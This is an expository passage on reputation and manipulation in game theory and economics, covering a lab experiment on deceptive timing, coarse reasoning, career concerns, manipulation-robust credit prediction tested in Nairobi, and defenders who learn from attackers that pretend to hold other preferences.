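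The large loan shows roughly why. If lenders know the borrower's payoffs, she can average at most $2,000 per loan period in equilibrium. This is because they will lend only when she is willing to repay, and she is willing to repay only when defaulting would leave her no better off.

Suppose instead that lenders think she might be a woman with a conscience, for whom repaying is worth $5,000 and defaulting $6,000. Lenders can imagine no borrower less tempted to default, so the woman with a conscience has nobody better to imitate and can average at most $5,000, which she earns by always repaying. The ordinary borrower can imitate her for a time, repaying three loans in four overall, the least that lenders will accept. But if this plan brought a loan in every period, the woman with a conscience would copy it and average 3/4 × $5,000 + 1/4 × $6,000, or $5,250, which is above her $5,000 limit.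 Lenders must therefore refuse about one time in 21 to bring her average down to $5,000. These refusals reduce the ordinary borrower's average from her Stackelberg value of $3,000 to about $2,857.

If lenders thought the smallest possible temptation was $100 instead of $1,000, she could get about $2,987. Imitating an almost incorruptible type is therefore nearly as useful as imitating a committed one.

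Pei also found that a seller who gets her highest payoff cannot act the same way in every round or randomise with the same odds each time. Her behaviour has to change with her record. The theory determines how often each type betrays its buyers in the long run, for all but two types. A committed type's record looks much the same at every stage, but a buyer dealing with one of Pei's sellers also has to work out which stage of her plan she has reached.

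## An experiment on telling the truth until the stakes are high

Before a key round, a predictor has to judge whether an agent with a clean record is about to betray it. Ettinger and Jehiel reported how well people do this in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (2021). One case they had in mind was the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network in the Second World War. German counterintelligence captured some of the network's radio transmitters and kept sending Moscow accurate and important information, presumably so that Moscow would believe a false message at a crucial moment. The plan did not quite succeed, because the network's captured leader warned Moscow.

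### The game

A sender and a receiver play 20 rounds. In each round, a computer picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and shows the number only to the sender, who reports it truthfully or falsely. The receiver states how likely he thinks it is that the number is 1, and then learns whether the report was true.

The receiver's doubt, *d*, is the probability he assigns to the report being false. The two players divide 100 points based on *d* as follows.

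| | Sender's points | Receiver's points |
|---|---|---|
| The report is true | 100*d*² | 100 − 100*d*² |
| The report is false | 100(1 − *d*)² | 100 − 100(1 − *d*)² |

A receiver who states a 10 percent doubt gets 99 points if the report is true and 19 if it is false. If he states a 50 percent doubt, he gets 75 either way. He scores best on average by stating the doubt he really has. Round five, the key round, counts five times as much as any other.

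In the standard sessions, two of every ten senders were machines that always told the truth. The other eight were people, mostly students in Paris, who gained points when receivers were wrong. Each person had to lie in 9, 10 or 11 of the 20 rounds but could choose when. Receivers knew the share of machines and that human senders lied half the time on average, but they didn't know what these senders were trying to achieve. Everyone played five games, with new random pairs each time. Ten sessions produced 500 games, 400 with human senders.

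Ettinger and Jehiel call it the deceptive tactic when a sender tells the truth in rounds one to four and lies in round five.

### Why the tactic should be rare

Machines never lie, so a sender's first lie reveals that she is human. If both players are fully rational, she then lies at random half the time and the receiver's doubt stays at 50 percent. She earns 25 points in each ordinary round and 125 in the key round if that round is still to come.

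Suppose all human senders used the deceptive tactic and receivers knew it. Receivers would believe every report in the first four rounds, and a sender would earn nothing from telling the truth. In the key round, receivers' doubt would be 80 percent, so a sender's lie would earn only 20 points. If she lied in the first round instead, she would earn 100 points at once and 200 more by the end of round five.

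In equilibrium, the senders who use the tactic cannot outnumber the machines. If they did, more than half of the senders with clean records would lie in the key round, and receivers' doubt would be above 50 percent. A sender who had told the truth four times would then earn more by telling it again. With one machine for every four people, at most a quarter of human senders can use the tactic.

The actual share is lower still, because senders must be indifferent about when to tell their first lie. If one round paid better than the others, senders would all lie first in that round, and receivers would expect it. The table shows the equilibrium for the standard sessions.

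| Round of first lie | Share of human senders | Receiver's doubt in that round | Sender's total for rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 39% | 238 |
| 2 | 24% | 31% | 238 |
| 3 | 11% | 20% | 238 |
| 4 | 3% | 8% | 238 |
| 5 | 14% | 35% | 238 |

The theory therefore predicts that 14 percent of human senders will use the deceptive tactic and that they will earn no more than the others.

### What the senders and receivers did

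In the experiment, 28 percent of human senders used the tactic, twice the predicted share. They earned an average of 361 points over the first five rounds, while senders who lied earlier earned 292. Ettinger and Jehiel's 2016 working paper had six standard sessions instead of ten, with nearly the same results: 27.5 percent of senders used the tactic, and the averages were 362 and 297. The equilibrium share in that paper was 15 percent.

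Even the senders who lied early earned more than the theory predicts. After a first lie, many receivers tried to guess the number instead of keeping their doubt at 50 percent. A receiver who is certain each time and wrong half the time gives the sender an average of 50 points a round instead of 25.

Receivers trusted clean records too much in round five, when the stakes were highest. Among receivers who had seen no lie, average doubt fell slowly from 33 percent in round one to just over 28 percent in round five, about the same as in round four. But only 100 of the 212 senders with clean records after four rounds were machines, and nearly all the others lied in round five, so doubt should have been about 53 percent.

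Some receivers noticed the danger. Of those who had seen four true reports, 24 percent became more trusting through round four and then more cautious in round five. Another 57 percent became steadily more trusting through the key round. Expected earnings over the five rounds averaged 695 points for the cautious group and 615 for the trusting group. A receiver who ignored every report and kept his doubt at 50 percent would have earned a certain 675, more than the trusting group averaged.

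### Three ways to read four true reports

A receiver who thinks that human senders lie at random half the time will expect only one in 16 of them to tell the truth four times in a row. He starts with a 20 percent probability that the sender is a machine. After four true reports, Bayes' rule gives

P(machine) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/16) = 0.2/0.25 = 80%

He thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the sender is human and expects a human sender to lie half the time, so he puts the chance of a lie in the key round at 10 percent.

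A receiver who expects every human sender to use the deceptive tactic learns nothing from the same four reports, because both people and machines would make them. He still puts the chance that the sender is a machine at 20 percent, and his doubt in the key round is 80 percent.

A third receiver expects a quarter of human senders to use the tactic and the rest to lie at random. He calculates that about 30 percent of human senders (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/16) will tell the truth four times.

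| What the receiver expects of human senders | Probability of a machine after four true reports | Doubt in the key round |
|---|---|---|
| All lie at random half the time | 80% | 10% |
| All use the deceptive tactic | 20% | 80% |
| A quarter use the tactic, the rest lie at random | 46% | 50% |

All three receivers start with the same prior and apply Bayes' rule correctly. The first is also right about how often human senders lie over the whole game, but he wrongly assumes that they are equally likely to lie in every round.

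A sender can exploit this mistake. Against the first receiver, whose doubt falls from 40 percent in round one to 10 percent in round five, the deceptive tactic earns her 36 points in the first four rounds and 405 in the key round, for a total of 441. Lying in the first round would earn her only 236 by the end of round five.

### Knowing only the average

Ettinger and Jehiel explain their results by assuming that three quarters of the participants reason in this coarse way. Coarse receivers know how often human senders lie on average and assume the rate never changes. Coarse senders do not see that a lie now affects how much the receiver trusts them later, so they lie at random. The remaining quarter are fully rational and know how common coarse reasoning is.

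*A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) introduced the idea and relates it to what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character and overlook their situation. A coarse receiver takes four true reports as evidence of an honest sender and overlooks that a dishonest one would have a good reason to wait until round five to lie.

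On this account, rational senders always use the deceptive tactic. Rational receivers copy the coarse receivers' doubts until round four, so that the sender will not realise which type she is facing, and then raise their doubt to 50 percent in the key round. The deceptive tactic earns the sender 441 points against a coarse receiver and 161 against a rational one. With three coarse receivers for every rational one, the average is 371, close to the 361 that senders actually earned.

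The model also predicts that 27 percent of human senders will follow the tactic, including a few coarse senders who do so by chance. This prediction is not independent evidence, because Ettinger and Jehiel chose the share of rational players to fit the senders' behaviour. That share also roughly matches the 24 percent of receivers who became cautious in the key round, which is more impressive.

When the game was changed so that only one sender in ten was a machine, the theory that assumes full rationality predicted that the share of human senders using the tactic would fall to 7.5 percent, but 25 percent still used it. When the key round counted ten times as much as the others, the predicted share rose to 18 percent and the observed share was 19 percent. However, the theory also implies that senders should have been indifferent about when to lie, so the tactic should have earned about as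 much as other plans. According to the working paper, the tactic earned 675 points in these sessions and other plans earned 403.

The estimate that three quarters of receivers are coarse is less secure. Only 57 percent of receivers who saw clean records showed the trusting pattern, and a statistical method that allowed for mistakes classified 58 percent as coarse. Receivers also changed their minds more slowly than the model predicts. With the model's mix of coarse and rational receivers, average doubt in the key round would be 20 percent, but in the experiment it was just over 28 percent.

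In other sessions, Ettinger and Jehiel asked receivers in each round how likely they were to be facing a machine. Cautious receivers hardly changed their estimate after a true report in round four, but raised it sharply after one in round five. Trusting receivers treated the two reports as equally good evidence of a machine. Cautious receivers therefore expected human senders to lie in the key round, and were not merely being careful because more points were at stake.

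The instructions gave receivers the average rate of lying but no information about its timing, which may have encouraged coarse reasoning. People who read customer ratings are in a similar position, but receivers who had to form their own view of the senders might have thought harder about when the senders would lie.

### Experience and the senders' aims

Receivers in the standard sessions did not become more cautious overall. The trusting pattern was as common in the fifth game as in the first two, at 56 percent. Their personal experience did affect how cautious they were, as the table shows for the last two games.

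| Receiver's experience in earlier games | Trusting pattern | Cautious in the key round |
|---|---|---|
| Had not met the deceptive tactic | 74% | 3% |
| Had met it at least once | 48% | 30% |

Receivers encountered the tactic by chance, so the difference probably reflects what they learned rather than how suspicious they were to begin with. But the groups were small, and nearly half of the receivers who had encountered the tactic still trusted a clean record in the key round.

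Ettinger and Jehiel also ran sessions in which receivers knew that human senders gained from their mistakes. Knowing this did not protect the receivers at first. Senders who used the tactic earned 375 points in the first game and 386 in the second, while those who used other plans earned 298 and 257. In the last three games the difference was no longer significant, with averages in the working paper of 285 for the tactic and 298 for the other plans.

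Receivers who knew the senders' aims learned more from being deceived. Of those who had already encountered the tactic, 60 percent were cautious in the key round of the last two games, and only 13 percent showed the trusting pattern. A receiver who knows that the sender wants him to be wrong can recognise a lie in the key round as part of a plan, while one who doesn't know this may mistake it for bad luck.

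In these sessions, 19 percent of human senders used the tactic over all five games (21 percent in the working paper). The share was slightly higher in the last two games, even though the tactic had become less profitable.

Outside the laboratory, a deceiver can often find new people to deceive. Ettinger and Jehiel mention Vincent, a waiter described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. When the first guest in a large party ordered a starter, Vincent would say it was not at its best that evening and recommend a cheaper one. The guests concluded that he was on their side, and later took his advice on an expensive wine. Ettinger and Jehiel suspect the trick would stop working if too many waiters used it. But each party sees only one evening of Vincent's behaviour, and new diners can replace those who catch on.

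### When the game ended at the key round

In three sessions, the game stopped after round five. This should make no difference to fully rational players. The last 15 rounds do not affect when they first lie, because every human sender has lied by the end of round five. The coarse-reasoning model predicts only a small change. The tactic's advantage over lying in the first round shrinks by 27 percent, but rational senders still have a good reason to use it.

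Only 12 of the 240 human senders, or 5 percent, used the tactic. If everybody had lied at random, 3 percent would have followed it by chance. The senders' choices looked random. Of the 46 who had told the truth for three rounds, 46 percent lied in the fourth, and of the 25 who had not lied before the key round, 48 percent lied in it.

Receivers were also more suspicious than in the longer game, this time without good reason. After four true reports, they put the chance of a lie at 38 percent on average, but only about 14 percent of senders with clean records went on to lie. That is close to the coarse receiver's estimate of 10 percent.

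The limit on lying in the standard game does not explain the result. The short game had no such limit, but neither did another set of 20-round sessions, in which 28 percent of senders used the tactic.

Ettinger and Jehiel acknowledge that their model does not explain the short game. They suggest that people may reason differently in a simpler game, or that the key round attracts more attention when it is also the last. Senders seemed too afraid that the tactic would fail. The result counts against treating the rational quarter as a fixed part of the population, because the number of people who plan a betrayal seems to depend on details of the game that should not matter under either theory.

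### Predictors who know only averages when every round counts the same

Coarse reasoning can also hurt predictors when there is no key round. In *Reputation with Analogical Reasoning*, Jehiel and Samuelson (2012) studied an agent who meets a long series of predictors, each of whom chooses between two actions. The predictors think she may be either a committed type, who acts with fixed probabilities, or an ordinary agent. They know how often each kind of agent takes each action on average, and use Bayes' rule to judge which kind they are facing. Their only mistake is to assume that the ordinary agent also acts with fixed probabilities. Jehiel and Samuelson argue that this is a natural assumption for people who rely on product reviews or consumer reports, which describe average quality but seldom the order of good and bad results.

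One of their examples is a government that decides each year whether to audit a taxpayer. The table gives the government's payoff first.

| | Taxpayer cheats | Taxpayer is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Government audits | 4, −2 | 3, −1 |
| Government does not audit | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |

Taxpayers prefer to be honest if the chance of an audit is above 80 percent and to cheat if it is below. The government gets its Stackelberg value of 3.2 by openly committing to audit at random 80 percent of the time. A very patient government can average almost 4 against coarse taxpayers, provided they think it might be committed to auditing at random at a rate either above or below 80 percent.

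Fictitious play is a simpler rule that responds to the average of the whole record. Jehiel and Samuelson proved that the most a patient agent can earn from coarse predictors in equilibrium is what she could earn against fictitious play. Suppose taxpayers follow this rule and cheat whenever the government has audited less than 80 percent of the time so far. Once the share reaches 80 percent, taxpayers are honest and the government skips an audit. The share then falls below 80 percent, taxpayers start to cheat, and the government audits them for four years until the share is back at 80 percent. The government earns 4 in every year of the cycle.

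The government audits exactly as often as it would under the open commitment. It earns more because it knows from its own record when taxpayers will cheat, and audits only then. The taxpayers average −1.6, although they could have had −0.8 by always being honest. No-regret learners with two actions would have lost less and held the government to about 3.2.

In repeated Newcomb's problem, this kind of timing brings no extra profit, because the agent wants the opaque box to be full whichever choice she makes. The predictor's coarse reasoning still helps her approach her Stackelberg value of $1,000,500. Suppose the only committed type the predictor considers takes one box 90 percent of the time. A patient agent facing a fully rational predictor could count on about $1,000,100 a round by imitating that type. If the predictor is coarse, she can get nearly $1,000,500, even without a type to imitate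 that takes one box half the time.

In the equilibria that Jehiel and Samuelson consider most interesting, the agent begins with a short phase in which she builds up her reputation, or uses up any excess, until the predictors are nearly indifferent between their two actions. She then keeps them there for the rest of the game. They may never find out whether she is committed, however long her record becomes, because they are fitting the wrong model to it.

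The taxpayers could discover their mistake by looking at the order of the audits, in which four years of audits are followed by a year without one. A taxpayer who noticed this could save his cheating for the fifth year. The average audit rate would not reveal the mistake, because the government really does audit 80 percent of the time.

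## Predictors that allow for manipulation

A predictor that expects agents to shape their records can try to correct for this. For example, an employer who thinks recruits work unusually hard in their first year can mark down first-year results before judging their ability. Bengt Holmström studied this kind of correction in a model of what economists now call career concerns.

### An employer who subtracts the effort

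The worker in Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* has no contract that pays her by results. Her wage depends on how able her employer thinks she is, and he judges this from her output. He can't see how hard she works, so she can influence what he learns by putting in more effort.

Suppose a worker's output is her ability plus her effort, and her ability is 10. Her employer expects an effort of 3. She makes that effort and produces 13, so he subtracts 3 and correctly concludes that her ability is 10. But if she made no effort while he still expected 3, she would produce 10 and he would rate her ability at 7.

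The employer can work out how much to subtract from the worker's rating if he knows what effort costs her. Suppose each unit of effort adds one point to her rating, each point is worth 1 to her in later pay, and an effort of *e* costs her *e*²/6. One more unit of effort then costs her about *e*/3, which reaches 1 when *e* is 3, so she stops there. If she made no effort, she would save 1.5 but lose 3 in later pay. Her ability doesn't affect this calculation, so every worker with the same costs adds 3 points, and the employer can subtract 3 from each of their ratings.

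She therefore manipulates the employer without deceiving him. If the effort produces something useful, he can pay her for it, as in Holmström's model, where the wage reflects the output he expects. If the effort only makes her results look better, she spends 1.5 to get the rating she would have had if nobody made the effort. She would gain by openly committing to stop, but he can't see what she does, so he has no reason to believe her.

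A long record weakens her motive, because if the employer averages ten years of results, an extra unit of output this year raises her rating by only a tenth of a point. She will work less hard than she did at the start of her career, so he should subtract less.

### When some people manipulate more cheaply

Now suppose half the workers can add to their output at half the previous cost, *e*²/12, and the other half cannot add anything. If each unit of output still raises a rating by one point, the manipulators add 6 and the others add 0. The average is still 3, but subtracting 3 overrates the manipulators by 3 and underrates the others by 3. A worker who produces 13 could have an ability of 7 or 13.

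The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik call this "muddled information". *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) explains that people's behaviour then reflects both what the predictor is meant to infer and how easily they can manipulate that behaviour, and the predictor cannot fully separate the two.

The employer can limit the damage by giving output less weight. Suppose abilities average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and have nothing to do with who can manipulate. If each unit of output raises a rating by *w* points, manipulators add only 6*w*. Once the employer has set the average rating correctly, his average squared error is

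9(1 − *w*)² + 9*w*⁴

The first term comes from understating real differences in ability, and the second from differences in manipulation. When *w* is 1, the typical error (the square root of this average) is 3, the same as if he ignored output and rated everyone at 10. The best weight is about 0.59, which reduces the error to 1.6.

He would miss this weight if he repeatedly fitted his rule to the latest results. Starting from a weight of 1, he would see that an extra unit of output goes with only half a unit of ability, and would cut the weight to 0.5. Manipulators would then manipulate less, the new results would support a weight of 0.8, and after more swings he would settle at 0.68, with an error of 1.7. He would put slightly too much weight on output because he ignores that a lower weight would discourage manipulation.

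Differences in how easily people can manipulate their behaviour can also help the predictor if they are related to what it predicts. Suppose workers with an ability of 13 can add 6 to their output, while those with an ability of 7 can add nothing. Their outputs are then 19 and 7, twice as far apart as their abilities, so an employer is less likely to confuse them when luck also affects output. Björkegren and colleagues compare this to the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, in which an act is informative because it is easier for some people than for others.

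### Phone use in Nairobi

Björkegren and colleagues tested these ideas on phone use in Kenya, where lending apps decide on loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. At the time of the study, 27 percent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. A later version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), cites a fraud reported by Bloomberg in 2015, in which a man spent months working out a lender's rule with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

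Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid people according to its prediction of their income, intelligence or overall phone activity. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed the app and answered a survey about themselves. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of how they used their phones, such as the number of calls they made, but not what they said or wrote.

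Each week, participants could accept a new challenge. In some weeks they received a fixed payment whatever they did, so the researchers could see how they normally behaved. In other weeks the app rewarded a single behaviour, paying, for example, 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers had also discussed with participants how they might change each behaviour, since people seeking a real loan would eventually find the easiest ways.

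The table shows how much people responded for each US cent that the app offered per action.

| Rewarded behaviour | Extra actions a week per cent offered |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | 24.5 |
| Weekend calls with people not in their contacts | 1.2 |
| Missed incoming calls | 1.2 |
| Missed outgoing calls | 0.7 |
| Different people called in working hours | 0.5 |

The two results for missed calls could be due to chance, but the other three almost certainly are not. Texting was easy to change because texts cost very little to send. People found it harder to change complex behaviours, such as how much their talk time varied, than simple averages. They also differed in how easily they could manipulate the app, as Frankel and Kartik's theory requires. Someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

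### A rule that includes the cost of manipulation

The researchers then compared two ways of turning phone use into payments. An ordinary rule gives the most weight to whatever best predicts income when nobody has a reason to change their behaviour. The robust rule also takes account of how people will respond. It assumes that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change, like the worker's effort, so that

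behaviour under the rule = usual behaviour + weight/cost

It then chooses the weights that give the smallest error after everyone has responded. If changing a behaviour were equally hard for everyone, all their scores would shift by the same amount, and the rule could subtract that shift, as Holmström's employer does. Because it is harder for some people than for others, the robust rule moves weight away from behaviours that are easy to change. The table shows the two rules for income, in US cents per action.

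| Behaviour | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Each text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Each text received | +0.07 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received between 6 and 10 p.m. | 0 | −0.12 |

In the last stage of the experiment, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted that they had a high income. Some participants received no further information, while others saw the payment formula in plain language and could move sliders to see how much different behaviour would earn.

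The formula rewarded making more calls and sending fewer texts. People who knew it made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts than in weeks without a reward. Those who did not know it tended to do the opposite, making about 7 fewer calls and sending 14 more texts. However, the changes varied so much from person to person that none of these averages was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The effect on the predictions was clearer. The table gives the typical error in the weekly payments, which averaged about $3.

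| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income, formula secret | $3.24 | $3.23 |
| Income, formula disclosed | $3.87 | $3.66 |
| All three characteristics, formula secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| All three characteristics, formula disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Across all three characteristics, disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23 percent. When both rules were public, the robust rule was 13 percent more accurate than the ordinary one. Its error was 8 percent higher than the ordinary rule's error when that rule was secret. In the later version of the study, Björkegren and colleagues estimate that disclosure worsened the ordinary rule by 23 percent (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and the robust rule by 9.3 percent (standard error 4.2 percentage points).

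These results show that accounting for manipulation can protect a predictor, but they don't show that its predictions were useful. In the original data, an ordinary rule with three features explained less than 2 percent of the variation in income. Paying everyone the same amount would have raised the error by only about 1 percent, so it would probably have beaten both disclosed rules for income. Phone use predicted overall phone activity much better, but the researchers calculated that measure from phone use. The comparison of disclosed rules also uses fewer than 500 weekly results.

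### Secrecy and refitting

Companies usually protect their rules by keeping them secret and periodically refitting them to new data. Secrecy protects a predictor only until someone works out the rule, just as hiding which round is scored works only until the player identifies that round.

Björkegren and colleagues simulated what can happen after that. In their example, a rule uses three behaviours. One is by far the most predictive, but it is also the easiest to change, and some people can manipulate their behaviour ten times as easily as others. The table gives the average squared error before and after people respond to each rule. A predictor that ignored behaviour and predicted the average for everyone would have an error of about 10.

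| Rule | Before people respond | After they respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 3,961 |
| Refitted once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Refitted three times | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Refitted 1,000 times | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Robust, with correct costs | 9.2 | 1.94 |
| Robust, with costs misjudged | 6.9 | 10.8 |

The refitted rules in the table use all the data so far. In this example, a predictor that uses only the latest data never settles down. When it gives the best behaviour a lot of weight, people manipulate that behaviour, so the next refit gives it little weight. People then stop manipulating the behaviour, so it looks reliable again and the predictor goes back to giving it a lot of weight.

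The robust rule reaches nearly the same error immediately, but only if it uses the correct costs. In the last row, the rule assumes that manipulation costs twice as much as it does and leaves out how changing one behaviour affects the cost of changing another. Its error is slightly higher than that of ignoring behaviour altogether, but two rounds of refitting reduce it to 2.5. A predictor with rough estimates of the costs could therefore start with a robust rule and refit it later, avoiding the very large errors of the first two ordinary rules.

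### Attackers who imitate someone else

When the app paid participants in Nairobi to change their behaviour, they had no reason to hide how easily they could do it. But an agent who knows that a predictor is learning from her responses may choose them to mislead it. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies a defender who tries different ways of guarding a set of targets and uses an attacker's choices to infer what he wants.

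In their example, the defender has one guard for two targets, A and B. A successful attack gives the attacker 3 at A and 1 at B, and gives the defender −1 at either. An attack on a guarded target gives both sides 0. The attacker can find out how often the guard is at each target, but not where the guard will be on a given day.

If the defender knows what the targets are worth to the attacker, she guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. He can then expect 0.75 from attacking either target. She can get him to choose A by guarding it very slightly less, and her average loss is 0.25.

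Suppose instead that he behaves throughout the learning period as if A were also worth only 1 to him. She concludes that he values the targets equally, so she guards each half the time. He then attacks A and gets an average of 1.5, twice as much as before, and her loss doubles to 0.5.

Attacking A is consistent with the values he pretends to have, so the defender has nothing to detect. She correctly predicts which target he will attack even though she is wrong about what he wants, so this is manipulation without deception. He could also get 1.5 by openly committing to attack A just under half the time, because she would then always guard B. This payoff is his Stackelberg value, so even a learner without swap regret could not keep him below it.

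Gan and colleagues proved that in games of this kind, an attacker can always do as well as possible by getting the defender to adopt her maximin strategy, which minimizes her loss if the attacker chooses the target that hurts her most. She can work out this strategy from her own payoffs, so she has learned nothing useful by watching him.

### Making imitation unprofitable

The defender can respond by deciding in advance how she will treat each type of attacker she might appear to face. If an attacker seems to value the targets equally, for instance, she could guard A 50 percent of the time and B 49 percent. Someone with those values would then prefer B. To keep up the act, the imitator must attack B too, which gives him an average of 0.51, less than the 0.75 he would get by revealing his true values.

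Against an attacker who really does value the targets equally, this policy raises the defender's loss only from 0.5 to 0.51. But she should not make the same adjustment against every attacker. If she guarded A 75 percent of the time and B 24 percent against an attacker who had shown his true preference for A, he would switch to B, and her loss would rise from 0.25 to 0.76.

Gan and colleagues score a policy by the ratio of the defender's payoff to what she would have got if the attacker had been truthful, taking the lowest ratio across all the attacker types she might face. When the number of types is finite, their algorithm finds the best policy efficiently. Under that policy, every attacker does best by acting on his true values.

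If the defender doesn't know which types of attacker are possible, she can use a simpler method. When several targets are equally attractive to the type she seems to face, she makes small random changes to her guarding so that the best target for that type varies. This makes little difference to an honest attacker, but an imitator values the targets differently and may have to attack one he doesn't want to keep up the imitation.

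In simulations with randomly generated attackers, a defender who ignored manipulation did almost as well as one who used the best policy. But when the possible attacker types always included one whose interests were exactly opposed to hers, other attackers could gain by imitating that type, and a defender who ignored manipulation lost much more. The best policy often recovered most of that loss.

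These policies assume that the attacker keeps pretending after the defender has finished learning. When she guards A 50 percent of the time and B 49 percent, an imitator who stops pretending can attack A and get 1.5 immediately. She will then know that he was pretending, but this helps her little if he waited for an important round. Gan and colleagues set this possibility aside to keep their model simple.

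### What a predictor can still learn

A predictor may be able to make perfect decisions even when people alter their behaviour. Suppose a lender wants to lend only to people whose credit score would be at least 600 if nobody manipulated it. Everyone can raise their score by up to 50 points and will do so to get a loan. If the lender sets the cutoff at 650, exactly the right people reach it. However, deserving applicants with true scores between 600 and 650 have to manipulate their scores to get a loan.

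If only half of the applicants know how to raise their scores, the lender can no longer avoid mistakes. A cutoff of 650 makes him turn away deserving applicants who don't know how, while a cutoff of 600 makes him accept undeserving ones who do. If scores are evenly spread, every cutoff between 600 and 650 produces the same number of mistakes, so he can choose only which kind to make. A lender who loses three times as much on a bad loan as he earns on a good one should choose 650.

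Finding a good rule can also take too much computation when there are many kinds of behaviour. According to Björkegren and colleagues, Moritz Hardt and others showed in 2016 that no known method quickly finds a nearly optimal rule in every case, but that fast methods exist for some kinds of manipulation cost.

Predictors also need a practical way to estimate those costs, since few can run an experiment like the one in Nairobi. In the original study, Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers and staff at the research centre, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. Their answers implied lower costs than those measured, but the two sets of costs had a correlation of 0.75.

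In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimated the costs from surveys with hypothetical questions. They used their model of behaviour to calculate how well the resulting rules would predict income. With the formula disclosed, the expected error was $3.88 for an ordinary rule, $3.64 for a robust rule based on the survey and $3.59 for one based on the experiment. The survey-based rule therefore achieved about four fifths of the experiment-based rule's reduction in error, even though the survey overstated the cost of sending texts about a hundredfold. Using the survey did not improve predictions of intelligence. The researchers did not test the survey-based rules on real participants.

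The appendix also covers lenders who see each applicant only once. The researchers repeatedly drew one rewarded week per participant and estimated the costs from only those weeks. The average over many draws almost exactly matched the estimates from the full data, though a lender with a single set of applicants would get a less precise estimate.

All these methods assume that manipulation changes the evidence but not the fact being predicted. Some manipulation changes both, as when a student studies to get a better mark and learns the subject. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people gave qualifying for a larger loan as one of their five main reasons for keeping savings in digital accounts. If those savings make them more likely to repay, a lender can openly reward saving and has no reason to make it harder.
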